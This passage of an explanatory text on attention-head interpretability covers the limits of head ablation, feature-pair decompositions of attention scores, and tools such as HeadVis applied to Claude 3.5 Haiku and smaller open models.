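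Kadem and Zheng also list limits of removing heads. Removal mostly tests whether a head is necessary, not whether it is enough to explain the behaviour. It can also disrupt the rest of the network, which is why Chen and colleagues intervened during training instead. Researchers have looked for milder replacements for a head's output. Wang and colleagues used averages because setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* uses the head's output on an unrelated text, which is at least an output the head really produces.

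A head can also have several roles, in which case a drop in performance doesn't show which one mattered. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had studied one head that helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to a previous one. On a wider range of texts, the same head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The strong attention between the tokens of a year stops after 1986. The researchers found this limit by trying one year after another, after neither the maps nor a more detailed analysis had revealed it.

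### Why a head attends to a particular word

Path patching can show which earlier heads influence a head's attention, but not what information they supply. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues split the attention score into parts that people can interpret.

Their method starts from features, which are patterns in a model's internal vectors that stand for something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a very large collection. Since the score is a product of two vectors, it then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

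$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_a \sum_b f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b$$

Here $f_a$ are the features at the attending token, and $g_b$ are the features at the token it attends to. The full sum also has terms for a constant and for whatever the features don't capture.

One of their examples is a prompt about a favourite aunt. The first sentence ends with "Aunt Mary Sue", the second breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is the one they report for the attention from the last "Mary" to "Sue":

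| Feature at the last "Mary" | With "token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" | With "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

An attention map would show a single line here, but the table shows two separate reasons for it. The pair with a value of 3.0 comes from the induction mechanism, which uses the mark that an earlier head left on "Sue". The pair with a value of 2.0 matches two words that both concern an aunt's name, which is unrelated to repetition.

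To test such explanations, Kamath and colleagues used a shorter prompt, in which the model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". They reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature at the first "Sally", but only where a chosen set of heads used it to compute their scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". To get this result, they had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate, as *The Hydra Effect* describes.

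Another example shows why the same line on two maps can have opposite meanings. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. In the yellow version, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one where these heads compute their queries. Attention to "banana" fell in the heads that detect a match and rose in those that detect a mismatch, and the answer changed to "No".

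The method explains a token's score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and the researchers still have to look for important competing tokens by hand. In the examples with aunts, they also ignored the effect of word position. Sometimes the next step is hidden in the part of a vector that the features don't capture.

### Feature-level explanations in 2026

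In 2026, Luger and colleagues turned the approach into a browsing tool, HeadVis, which combines attention maps with these feature pairs. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku performs induction on rhymes. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because a feature for the vowel at the end of a line matches one for a line break after that vowel. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so only its matching is looser.

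Another of their examples shows how misleading a column label can be. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gives 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". The feature pairs show that the vector at "a" contains information about Zambia, which Luger and colleagues traced to an earlier head that had copied it from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head seems to attend from a country to something that doesn't belong to that country. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so a mismatch explains part of the pattern but not all.

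Most published examples come from older or fairly small models. HeadVis also covers Google's Gemma 3 1B, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores in similar ways in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a method from Fudan University that people can try on Qwen3 1.7B. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, that it experimented with attribution graphs when assessing the model's alignment. These graphs are diagrams of interacting features, which Kamath and colleagues extended to attention.

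It is also unclear whether a head is the right unit to explain. Luger and colleagues suspected that some behaviours are spread over several heads, but had no confirmed example from a real language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the learned matrices of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simpler parts, without assuming that each part belongs to one head. The parts in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. The behaviours they analysed this way included attention to the previous token, which is the first step of the induction mechanism.
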